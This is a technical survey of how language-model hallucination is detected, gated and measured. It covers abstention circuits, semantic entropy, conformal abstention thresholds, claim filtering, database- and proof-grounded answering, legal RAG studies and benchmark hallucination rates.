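Components that follow the pressure have little effect on the margin. In the median model, only 5.2% of components resisted the pressure, and these make up the circuit. The components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. When a model wrongly answers, the push towards answering has built up through most of the network, and the later correction is too weak to reverse it.

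Strengthening the correction helps only partly. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention components by up to 3, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even multiplying the output by 1,000 left the share of unanswerable questions they answered well above zero.

The circuit is more useful as input to a separate gate. The researchers trained a small neural network on each component's contribution to the margin to predict whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it withheld answers to only 12.7% of answerable questions. It also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

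A gate that is wrong in nearly a fifth of cases is far from a guarantee. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not cover publicly recorded facts that the model never learned. Because the margin is measured before the model's first token, it can miss cases where the model changes course partway through an answer.

### Agreement, semantic entropy and trained probes

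A gate can also work without access to a model's internals by asking the same question several times. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) take one answer from Google's Gemini Pro with the randomness switched off and ten more with it on. The model then compares the first answer with each of the others, and the number of matches, from 0 to 10, is the confidence score. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested applies the same idea to only two answers and abstains when they disagree.

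Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement across the whole set of answers. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "15 June" and "June 15th" fall into one group. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three groups of one answer each, so H = ln 3, or about 1.1. Three answers with the same date would give H = 0.

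The probability of an answer's exact words falls as the answer gets longer, whether or not it is true. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that counting matches and using word probability performed about equally on short trivia answers, but on a dataset with longer answers, counting matches could meet the same error limit with far fewer abstentions.

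Agreement checks fail when a model fabricates consistently. Repeated samples come from the same probability distribution, so they show how concentrated that distribution is, not whether its most likely answer is true. If a model gives the same false book title 95% of the time, ten samples will all contain that title about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). More samples would only estimate the 95% more precisely. With randomness switched off, the samples are usually identical, so the check has no value. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence.

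A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer will be wrong or a question is unanswerable. It learns to do this from labelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of signal on held-out questions from their three benchmarks. Their results are averages over the ten models, and random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

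| Signal | Ranks an answerable and an unanswerable question correctly | Decides correctly whether to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53% | 55% |
| Agreement between different models | 67% | 67% |
| Commit-abstain margin | 78% | 69% |
| HaMI, a trained probe | 84% | 79% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 86% | 81% |

Semantic entropy probably does badly here because the benchmarks test whether a question can be answered, and a model can give the same unsupported answer every time. It could do better at catching invented dates that vary from one attempt to the next.

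The probes need labelled examples, which fits Karbasi and colleagues' theorem that detectors generally cannot succeed if they are trained only on true statements. The probes may also learn signs of error that are specific to their training questions. On one of the new benchmarks, the network trained on the circuit was right 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the model.

### A gate that combines three signals

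Because different signals miss different fabrications, a developer might combine several. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, does this with three scores between 0 and 1. Agreement (A) is the share of three sampled answers that belong to the majority. Stability (P) measures how many words the answer shares with the answer to a rephrased question. Citation coverage (C) is the share of the answer's content words that can be traced to the supplied documents. The gate computes

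S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The composite system also instructs the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and it withholds an answer if either the model or the gate abstains.

Hintsanen tested this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. One kind could be answered from the supplied text. The others lacked the needed evidence, came with contradictory sources, came with related documents that did not contain the answer, or were worded to push the model to answer confidently without evidence. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which each system hallucinated.

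| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

For the two stronger models, the instruction had already brought the rate to zero, so the gate could not improve it. The instruction also made each model withhold one of the ten answers it should have given, and the composite system did the same. The gate used alone withheld none of them. With so few questions of each kind, these rates are very imprecise.

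The gate did worst when sources contradicted each other, letting through seven out of ten answers from both GPT-4o models. The model picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so the answer looked well supported. Hintsanen reports scores of at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for coverage in these cases. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three has S = 1 − 1.39/3, or about 0.54, just below the cut-off.

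A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, without supporting documents. Without safeguards, the models answered every question. With the instruction alone, both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. With the gate alone, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on all 100 and the other two models on 98 and 99. The composite system let through two answers from GPT-4o-mini and none from the others.

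These results show that the gate can enforce abstention when a model does not follow its instructions, but not that it can detect a fabrication. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so a program that always abstained would have scored 100%. With no documents, C is always 0, and an answer passes only if A + P is at least 1.35. Even three identical answers would need a stability score of at least 0.35 to pass. The gate would therefore withhold many correct answers to questions asked without documents. The composite system also needs a lot of computation, about 22 calls to the model for each question.

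### From a calibration set to a threshold

Hintsanen's threshold of 0.55 carries no guarantee. Choosing a better one is a problem in selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

A developer can tune the threshold on held-out questions until the error rate looks acceptable, but the rate on new questions may be higher. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of tuning and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for the result.

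Conformal abstention adds a small correction that makes a guarantee possible. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. An abstention does not count as an error, but it stays in the total. The method has five steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, drawn in the same way as future questions. This is the calibration set.
2. Have the model answer each one, record its confidence score and grade the answer.
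3. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly. Call this number k.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the target α.
5. Fix that threshold, and abstain on every future question that scores below it.

With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the rule requires

(k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.05

so k + 1 can be at most 50.05, and the rule permits at most 49 errors. Suppose the confidence score is the number of matching samples out of ten, and calibration gives these invented results:

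| Matches required | Questions answered | Answered wrongly | (k + 1)/1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 840 | 118 | 11.9% |
| 7 | 720 | 71 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 640 | 49 | 4.995% |
| 9 | 520 | 26 | 2.7% |

The rule picks 8. One more error at that level would have pushed the figure to 5.1% and the threshold to 9.

To see why the rule works, we can add the next user's question to the calibration set, making 1,001 questions. An observer who knew all the answers could pick the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 50 of them wrongly. The rule never picks a lower threshold than this, because it counts the new question as an error in advance. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly at the observer's threshold is at most 50/1,001, just below 5%. Raising the threshold never adds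 an error, so the chance is no higher at the rule's threshold.

This argument works for any confidence score. A useless score makes the system abstain more often, but it does not break the guarantee.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future questions. A developer who draws unusually easy calibration questions will get a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give bounds that hold with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set. For 1,000 questions and a 5% target, one of these bounds gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 8.8%.

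### Why the certified rate is never zero

If the system makes no errors during calibration, k is 0 and the rule gives 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 questions, the lowest target it can certify is about 0.1%. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration questions with no wrong answers at the chosen threshold. No finite n brings the figure to zero, because a finite sample can always miss a sufficiently rare error.

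The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used an automatic grader to compare long answers with the correct ones, and it made four mistakes in a sample of 100 that they checked by hand. They calculate that the measured error rate could be as much as 5 percentage points below the true one on average, so a certified error rate of 5% might actually be 10%. For a target of one error in a million, even a tiny rate of grading mistakes would matter more than the target.

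*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that turn questions into database queries. A grader can run the query and compare the result with the expected one, but a wrong query may return the right result by coincidence. The certificate then covers only the errors that the grader can detect, and it may miss others that matter to users.

### What the guarantee leaves out

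The proof requires the calibration questions and the future question to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this condition. If a company calibrates its gate on trivia and then offers the product to doctors, the guarantee no longer applies. Newer methods, such as the one in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), still assume exchangeable or independent data.

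The average can also hide failures on particular subjects. Suppose 90% of questions concern geography and 10% concern birthdays. A system that never errs on geography but answers half the birthday questions wrongly has an overall error rate of 5%. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li note that a single threshold can give too little protection on hard prompts, and they let the threshold vary with features of the prompt.

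*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials when the mix of questions shifted towards harder ones. Separate thresholds for groups of questions kept the error rate at or near the limit. But in one comparison, setting thresholds by subject and difficulty reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%.

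An adversary who keeps asking one question that the system gets wrong creates a more extreme shift. The 5% limit does not apply to this adversary, whose questions do not come from the calibration source.

Even when the assumption holds, a user may care more about the error rate among the answers given. In the example above, 49 of the 640 answers are wrong, or 7.7%. A system that answered only 98 of the 1,000 questions could get half of them wrong and still meet the 5% target.

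*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, instead controls the error rate among answered questions. For each threshold, the method uses only the calibration questions that the system would answer, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the number it gets wrong. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target error rate. If the data are independent draws from one source, the error rate among answered questions stays below the target with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

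*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) starts from the same requirement and rewrites it as

E[Z] − α · E[S] ≤ 0

Here S is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and Z is 1 only if it answers wrongly. This replaces a ratio of two unknown averages with a difference, which is easier to estimate.

Any such limit forces a weak model to abstain often. According to a result by Kotte that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* reports, a model with an error rate μ above the target α must abstain on at least a fraction

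(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of questions. This is easy to check for a perfect gate that withholds only wrong answers. If it withholds a fraction T of all answers, μ − T of the questions still get wrong answers, out of 1 − T that get any answer, and setting the ratio equal to α gives the formula. A model that is wrong 75% of the time, as o4-mini was on SimpleQA, would have to abstain on at least 74% of questions to meet a 5% target. Real gates also withhold some right answers, so they must abstain more.

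*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees on both how often the system answers and how often it is right. In the experiments, 25% of the system's answers were still wrong.

None of these limits applies directly to fabrication, since a lucky guess counts as a success. Undecidable queries may also be missing from the calibration set, since developers usually build it from questions with known answers. For a limit to cover these queries, developers have to include them in realistic proportions and count every definite answer to them as an error.

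### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

For a long answer, abstaining because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the system make its answer less specific until it is likely to be entirely correct. A simple way to do this is to delete claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure:

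1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Check the claims against a reference answer, and record the highest score of any unsupported claim in each answer.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In future answers, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

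With 1,000 calibration answers and a 5% target, the threshold is the 951st score. At most 49 of the calibration answers then keep an unsupported claim, the same number as in the abstention example. For a new answer from the same source, the probability that all the remaining claims are supported is at least 95%.

Suppose a draft biography gives a scientist's field with a score of 0.9, her university with 0.8 and her birthday with 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the system removes the birthday and keeps the rest. If the model were consistently wrong about the birthday, the claim might score 0.95 and survive. The procedure can also delete everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Wang, Duan and colleagues object that it may remove many accurate claims and leave a vague answer.

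Deleting claims one at a time can leave other claims unsupported. For example, if a proof derives its third step from its second, deleting the second leaves no support for the third. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a refinement, coherent factuality, that represents claims as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each claim to those that follow from it. The system keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. The guarantee assumes that the arrows are correct, but in practice nobody may know which arrows are correct.

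Several later methods change what the system scores or how it uses the threshold. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* applies the approach to the importance of the content a summary keeps. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) makes claim filtering adaptive. *IntroConformal* (2026) extends the method to models that describe images. It asks the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true and uses the probability of the reply as the score. This avoids the need for a second model, but a model that is confident in a false claim may confirm it.

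*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) replaces deletion with sampling from the answers whose claims have a high enough combined score. This keeps the text coherent and made the results more useful than deletion did, especially when claims depended on each other. However, the method has to estimate how much probability the model gives to such answers. For an unlisted birthday, the model may give them almost none, which makes the estimate unstable or even undefined.

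## Systems that assert only what they can check

A conformal threshold limits the average error rate but still lets some errors through. A developer who wants a guarantee on every input can instead restrict what the system may assert. A language model may interpret the question or draft an answer, but only output that passes a fixed check reaches the user. If the check accepts only answers with a certain property, such as matching a database entry, then every released answer has that property, whatever the model produces or the user types. The guarantee covers only that property, so a released answer may still be false.

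### Answers from a database

The strictest design is a table of capitals that accepts questions in one fixed form. The database software company Stardog describes a more flexible one in *19 Questions about LLM Hallucinations* (2024). A language model translates the user's question into a formal database query, and ordinary software runs the query on trusted data. The user sees either the stored result or "I don't know". Stardog contrasts this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software adds relevant documents to the prompt and the model writes the answer itself. A RAG model can ignore the documents, and according to a study Stardog cites, it is more likely to do so the further they depart from what it learned in training.

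The database design guarantees that every value on the screen comes from the database. The answer is correct only if the records are true and the query matches the question. Suppose a user asks when Maria Silva was born, and the model writes a query for the date she joined the company. The database returns 15 June 2009, a real entry that answers a different question. Stardog calls a system safe if users never see hallucinations and nothing they see depends logically on one. A mistaken query breaks the second condition, because the model's error determined which entry appeared.

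Software can reduce this problem by printing the record's labels with the answer, as in "Date of joining, Maria Silva, employee 4471: 15 June 2009". If the model misread the question, this statement still matches the database, and the user can see that it answers a different question.

Negative answers and totals require the assumption that the database is complete. If a search for an interaction between two drugs finds nothing, the system can safely reply "This database lists no interaction", but the empty result does not establish the stronger claim "These drugs do not interact".

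The design can answer only questions whose answers are in the stored fields or computable from them. It can't explain a result unless someone has stored the explanation.

### Quoting approved sources

Verbatim quotation allows a system to use documents that nobody has converted into database records. Karpowicz considers a design for organisations whose models invent both advice and the quotations meant to support it. It has three stages:

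1. A search tool fetches passages from trusted documents.
2. Software shows the user these passages unaltered, without any processing by a language model.
3. A language model then summarises them.

The first two stages guarantee that every passage on the screen appears in an approved document. A model could help choose the passages without weakening this guarantee, as long as it outputs only a document number and the passage's start and end positions, and software copies the text.

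An exact quotation can still mislead. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal research tool that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A system that quoted *Casey* word for word would pass the quotation check but give a lawyer law that no longer applies.

Quotation also leaves the user to combine passages and work out what they imply. The third stage does this for the user, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the model may misread the passages or add causal links they do not contain. Karpowicz doubts that readers will reliably notice these errors, because the sources may be too technical for them and people tend to accept a convincing story.

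### Retrieval without a check in legal research

Legal research companies advertised RAG as a remedy for hallucination. According to the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters of avoiding them, and LexisNexis of "hallucination-free" legal citations. Their tools gave the model real legal documents, but the model still wrote the answers.

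Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%, while the company's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval reduced the problem but was far from eliminating it.

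Different checks would have caught different failures. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, which a quotation check would have blocked. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case and added more false information. Checking that the case exists would not have caught this error. A promise that citations are real has the same limit, because a real case may not support the sentence that cites it.

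LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that these tests used products from May 2024 and advises caution because the flaws appear to concern older versions. The percentages therefore can't be taken as error rates for current tools.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A system can write its own sentences and keep a guarantee if a checker tests every claim against approved evidence. To define what the evidence supports, Karpowicz starts with the evidence and adds everything that permitted reasoning steps derive from it, then repeats this until nothing new appears. Call the resulting set of claims E*. If K(r) is the set of claims in a response r, the response is grounded when

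K(r) ⊆ E*

A program can decide this for every response if each response makes finitely many claims and a procedure decides whether any given claim belongs to E*.

Suppose a user asks an archive, "Who designed the Vale bridge, and when was she born?" The approved evidence in this invented example has four facts and one rule:

- Ines Duarte designed the Vale bridge.
- The Vale bridge opened in 1931.
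- Ines Duarte studied in Porto.
- Porto is in Portugal.
- Rule: anyone who studied in a city studied in the country where that city lies.

The rule adds only one fact, that Duarte studied in Portugal, so E* contains five facts and a program can search all of them. The language model drafts this answer: "Ines Duarte, who was born on 15 June 1894 and studied in Portugal, designed the Vale bridge." The system splits the draft into three claims and tests each one.

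| Claim | Test against the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Duarte designed the Vale bridge | Listed | Release |
| Duarte studied in Portugal | Follows from two facts and the rule | Release |
| Duarte was born on 15 June 1894 | Neither listed nor derivable | Withhold |

The user receives "Ines Duarte designed the Vale bridge. She studied in Portugal. I found no date of birth for her in this archive." The last sentence is also a claim, so software should print it only after completing the search. If the user had asked only for her date of birth, the system would have abstained even if the model had learned the right date in training, so a grounding check reduces coverage.

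The checker can prevent unsupported claims without deciding every claim. It can release a claim when it finds a valid derivation and withhold it when time runs out, as the step-limited halting checker does. Karpowicz's second condition matters for coverage, because without it the checker may never confirm some supported claims. He also proves that a checker that rules correctly on every possible claim must have enough information to reconstruct E*, since anyone could submit claims one at a time and record the verdicts. A checker for a narrow range of claims may need less information.

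His definition of a safe response counts the question's content as evidence. If that content includes the question's assumptions, a false premise could count as support for an answer. A system meant to resist false premises, such as a question about Churchill's inaugural address, should therefore exclude the user's assumptions from the evidence.

Another assumption is that new evidence never invalidates an old conclusion. This holds in mathematics but often not in law, where a later ruling can overturn an earlier one and a general rule can have exceptions. Karpowicz notes that such reasoning would need a more complex definition. Without one, an archive containing both *Casey* and the decision that overruled it could still appear to support the old standard.

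### Missed claims and fallible checkers

Splitting a prose answer into claims is itself error-prone. From the draft "After returning from exile, Duarte designed the Vale bridge," a splitter might extract only the claim about the bridge, and the unsupported claim about exile would reach the user unchecked. To prevent this, the system can discard the draft and build its reply by putting the approved claims into fixed sentence templates. The reply may be stilted, but it contains only claims that have been checked.

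Judging whether a passage supports a claim is also difficult in free prose, so developers often use another language model to do it. The guarantee then depends on that model's judgement. If it wrongly accepts 1% of unsupported claims, a service that drafts 10,000 unsupported claims a day will release about 100 of them. Someone who can try many wordings of an unsupported claim may also find one that the checker reliably accepts. Adding a second checker reduces the error rate only where the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make many of the same ones.

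### Karpowicz's impossibility theorems

The title of Karpowicz's paper suggests that controlling hallucination is fundamentally impossible, but its impossibility theorems do not rule out a grounding check. They concern how a language model combines information internally. The first treats the model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction who each hold some knowledge and try to influence the answer. It considers four desirable properties:

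- **Truthfulness:** no component gains by misreporting its knowledge, whatever the others report.
- **Conservation:** the charges and credits that components receive for their influence sum to zero.
- **Participation:** no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality:** the response is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no mechanism has all four properties when the components contest the same knowledge, as when they all hold the same relevant fact. In a simple case with two components, truthfulness determines each component's charge except for a part that depends on the other's report. For the charges to balance, these two parts must add up to a certain total. If both components hold the same fact, worth one unit, this total is 0 when neither reveals it and 1 when one or both do.

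Let a₀ and a₁ be the first component's free part when the second withholds or reveals the fact, and let b₀ and b₁ be the second's free part when the first does so. The charges balance only if

a₀ + b₀ = 0, a₀ + b₁ = 1, a₁ + b₀ = 1, a₁ + b₁ = 1

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives a₁ + b₁ = 2, which contradicts the fourth. If the components held different facts worth one unit each, the fourth total would be 2 and the contradiction would disappear.

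The proof depends on strong assumptions. Honesty must be each component's best policy whatever the others do, and Karpowicz notes that known mechanisms can balance the charges if honesty only has to be best on average. The conflict also requires that no available response states the whole relevant truth. In his tests, adding one such response removed the conflict. Karpowicz leaves empirical tests of whether the auction describes a real network to later work.

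The other two theorems compare the confidence of a combined prediction with that of its parts. Suppose two components give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average penalty under the usual training loss, −ln p, is about 1.20. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a penalty of about 0.69. Under the second theorem, this difference of 0.51 counts as an imbalance, and it appears whenever the components assign that word different probabilities.

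The third theorem shows that any model that adds up its components' scores has an imbalance, whether or not the components disagree. Karpowicz calculates an imbalance of 5.563 for a tiny network that continues "The quick brown", even though the network's most likely next word, "fox", is correct. Treating two components as one would change this number without changing the output. The imbalance therefore cannot show whether an answer is false or unsupported, as Karpowicz acknowledges. It also doesn't prevent a separate program from withholding a birthday that is not in the archive.

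### True, false and unknown

In a logic problem, the premises are the evidence. If they are consistent, a hypothesis is true when they entail it, false when they entail its negation, and unknown when they entail neither. Suppose the premises are "Every committee member voted" and "Ana voted". It is unknown whether Ana is a committee member, because she could have voted as a member or as an outsider. Describing these two situations proves that "unknown" is the right label.

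A model may also output "unknown" because it missed a deduction. If we added the premise that only committee members voted, Ana would have to be a member, and "unknown" would describe the model's uncertainty, not what follows from the premises. As with claims of independence in mathematics, a system should have a proof like the one above before it tells the user that the premises leave a question open.

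Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, try to reduce mistaken uses of "unknown". Their method asks a language model about a hypothesis and its negation, whose labels must be opposites unless both are unknown. It works as follows:

1. If the two labels are definite and opposite, accept them.
2. If either label is "unknown", ask the model to look again for a decisive argument or a missing premise.
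3. If only one label is then definite, use it to infer the other.
4. If both are still "unknown", ask two yes-or-no questions, whether the premises entail the hypothesis and whether they entail its negation. Give a definite label only if exactly one reply is yes.
5. If two definite labels conflict, ask the model to choose between them.

They tested this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a benchmark that supplies the premises and hypotheses as logical formulas. The premises prove or disprove 135 of the hypotheses and leave the other 69 unknown.

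| Model and method | Correct labels | Settled hypotheses labelled "unknown" | Unknown hypotheses given a definite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one question | 63.7% | 41.5% | 8 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2, full method | 68.1% | 36.3% | 8 of 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | 42.2% | 72.6% | 13 of 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method | 49.0% | 53.3% | 21 of 69 |

The method improved accuracy for both models, but with it Claude gave 21 definite answers to questions that the premises did not settle, up from 13. That is worse by the standard of never fabricating an answer. The prompts allowed no written reasoning, so neither model's score shows the best it could do.

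Consistent labels can still be wrong. When the premises settle neither a hypothesis nor its negation, a model can still call the hypothesis true and its negation false, and the method will accept the pair immediately. Huang and colleagues do not claim the kind of guarantee that a logic solver gives. Because FOLIO supplies formulas, a solver could work on them directly and give a definite label only when it has a proof. The formulas are in first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide every question in that logic, so a general solver must sometimes stop without an answer.

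### Commercial automated-reasoning checks

Most questions arrive in ordinary language and need to be translated before a solver can process them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that does this for company rules, such as those on employee benefits or mortgage approvals. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and the software extracts a policy consisting of variables and logical rules. When a chatbot later drafts an answer, a language model translates the conversation into values for those variables, and logic software tests them against the rules.

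For example, suppose a policy grants parental leave after 12 months of service. A chatbot tells an employee, "You have worked here for 10 months, so you qualify." The translating model sets the length of service to 10 months and eligibility to true, and the logic software finds a contradiction. But if the employee wrote "since last spring" and the translating model wrongly turned this into 12 months, the software would find no contradiction, because those values satisfy the policy.

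A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note," which the checks might approve if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The rules extracted from the document can also be wrong, and AWS provides a report on how closely they match it. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

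AWS's advertising has at times implied more certainty than this process can provide. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised tools that were "not guessing or predicting accuracy", which describes the logic software but not the language model that prepares its input. Eight months later, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, a best-case figure from AWS itself. AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

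The product reports its findings but does not block anything, so the customer's software must decide what to release. To restrict the chatbot to approved answers, that software would have to withhold every answer without a "valid" verdict, including those reported as ambiguous or too complex. It would also have to handle any part of an answer unrelated to the policy, because the checks ignore such text.

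### Answers with machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants offer the strongest check of reasoning. In a program such as Lean, a user or a language model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A question-answering system can use this check by releasing a statement only if the kernel accepts its proof. The model can then guess freely, because the kernel rejects bad proofs and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

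A checked proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel works correctly, the axioms are consistent, and the proof adds no extra axioms and leaves no step unproved. Software can list the axioms a proof uses, so the system can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved set.

The check does not establish that the formal statement means what the user asked. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, so that users don't have to prove a divisor is not zero each time they write a fraction. Lean therefore accepts a proof of 1/0 = 0. A system that told a student "One divided by zero is zero" would have a valid proof but would mislead the student, because the expression is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. A mathematician can guard against this by reading the formal statement, which is often much shorter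 than the proof. An automatic service lacks this safeguard unless it shows the statement to a user who understands the notation.

These systems can answer only questions that someone can state formally and for which the system finds a proof. Mathematical axioms don't imply facts such as a person's birthday. A developer could add an archive's records as axioms and have the kernel check deductions from them, but a proof would then show only that the date follows from the archive, so the kernel would also accept a date that a clerk had entered incorrectly.

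## How often current models fabricate

A developer can prove that a system never makes certain assertions if a fixed check controls what it can release. With an ordinary chatbot, researchers have to ask questions and count the fabrications. Published rates range from 1% or less to more than 90%, partly because models differ and partly because tests use different questions and count different things.

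### Right, wrong and abstained

Most tests sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% if measured over all questions, 33% over the 90 it answered, or 75% over the 40 it did not answer correctly. The table compares model A with a model that gets fewer questions right but abstains more often.

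| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 30 / 10 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 37.5% |

Someone who asks either model all 100 questions will get 30 wrong answers. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs the error rate among answered questions, which favours A. The last rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right answer, and it favours B. It is the closest of the three to measuring a tendency to fabricate, but it can rise as a model learns. If A learned the answers to the ten questions on which it abstained, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and its rate would rise from 75% to 100% without any new errors.

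Reports sometimes confuse these rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The report instead describes the 88% as a share of total answers, which would make the two rates add up to 142%.

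These rates don't separate fabrications from ordinary errors, and they all count lucky guesses as correct. Questions with no answer avoid both problems, because any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

### Short factual questions

The 88% comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models answer without documents or search tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

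Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in the four categories, the test reports

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

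The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. When the test launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it still got more questions wrong (about 22%) than right (16%).

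In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions, and the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

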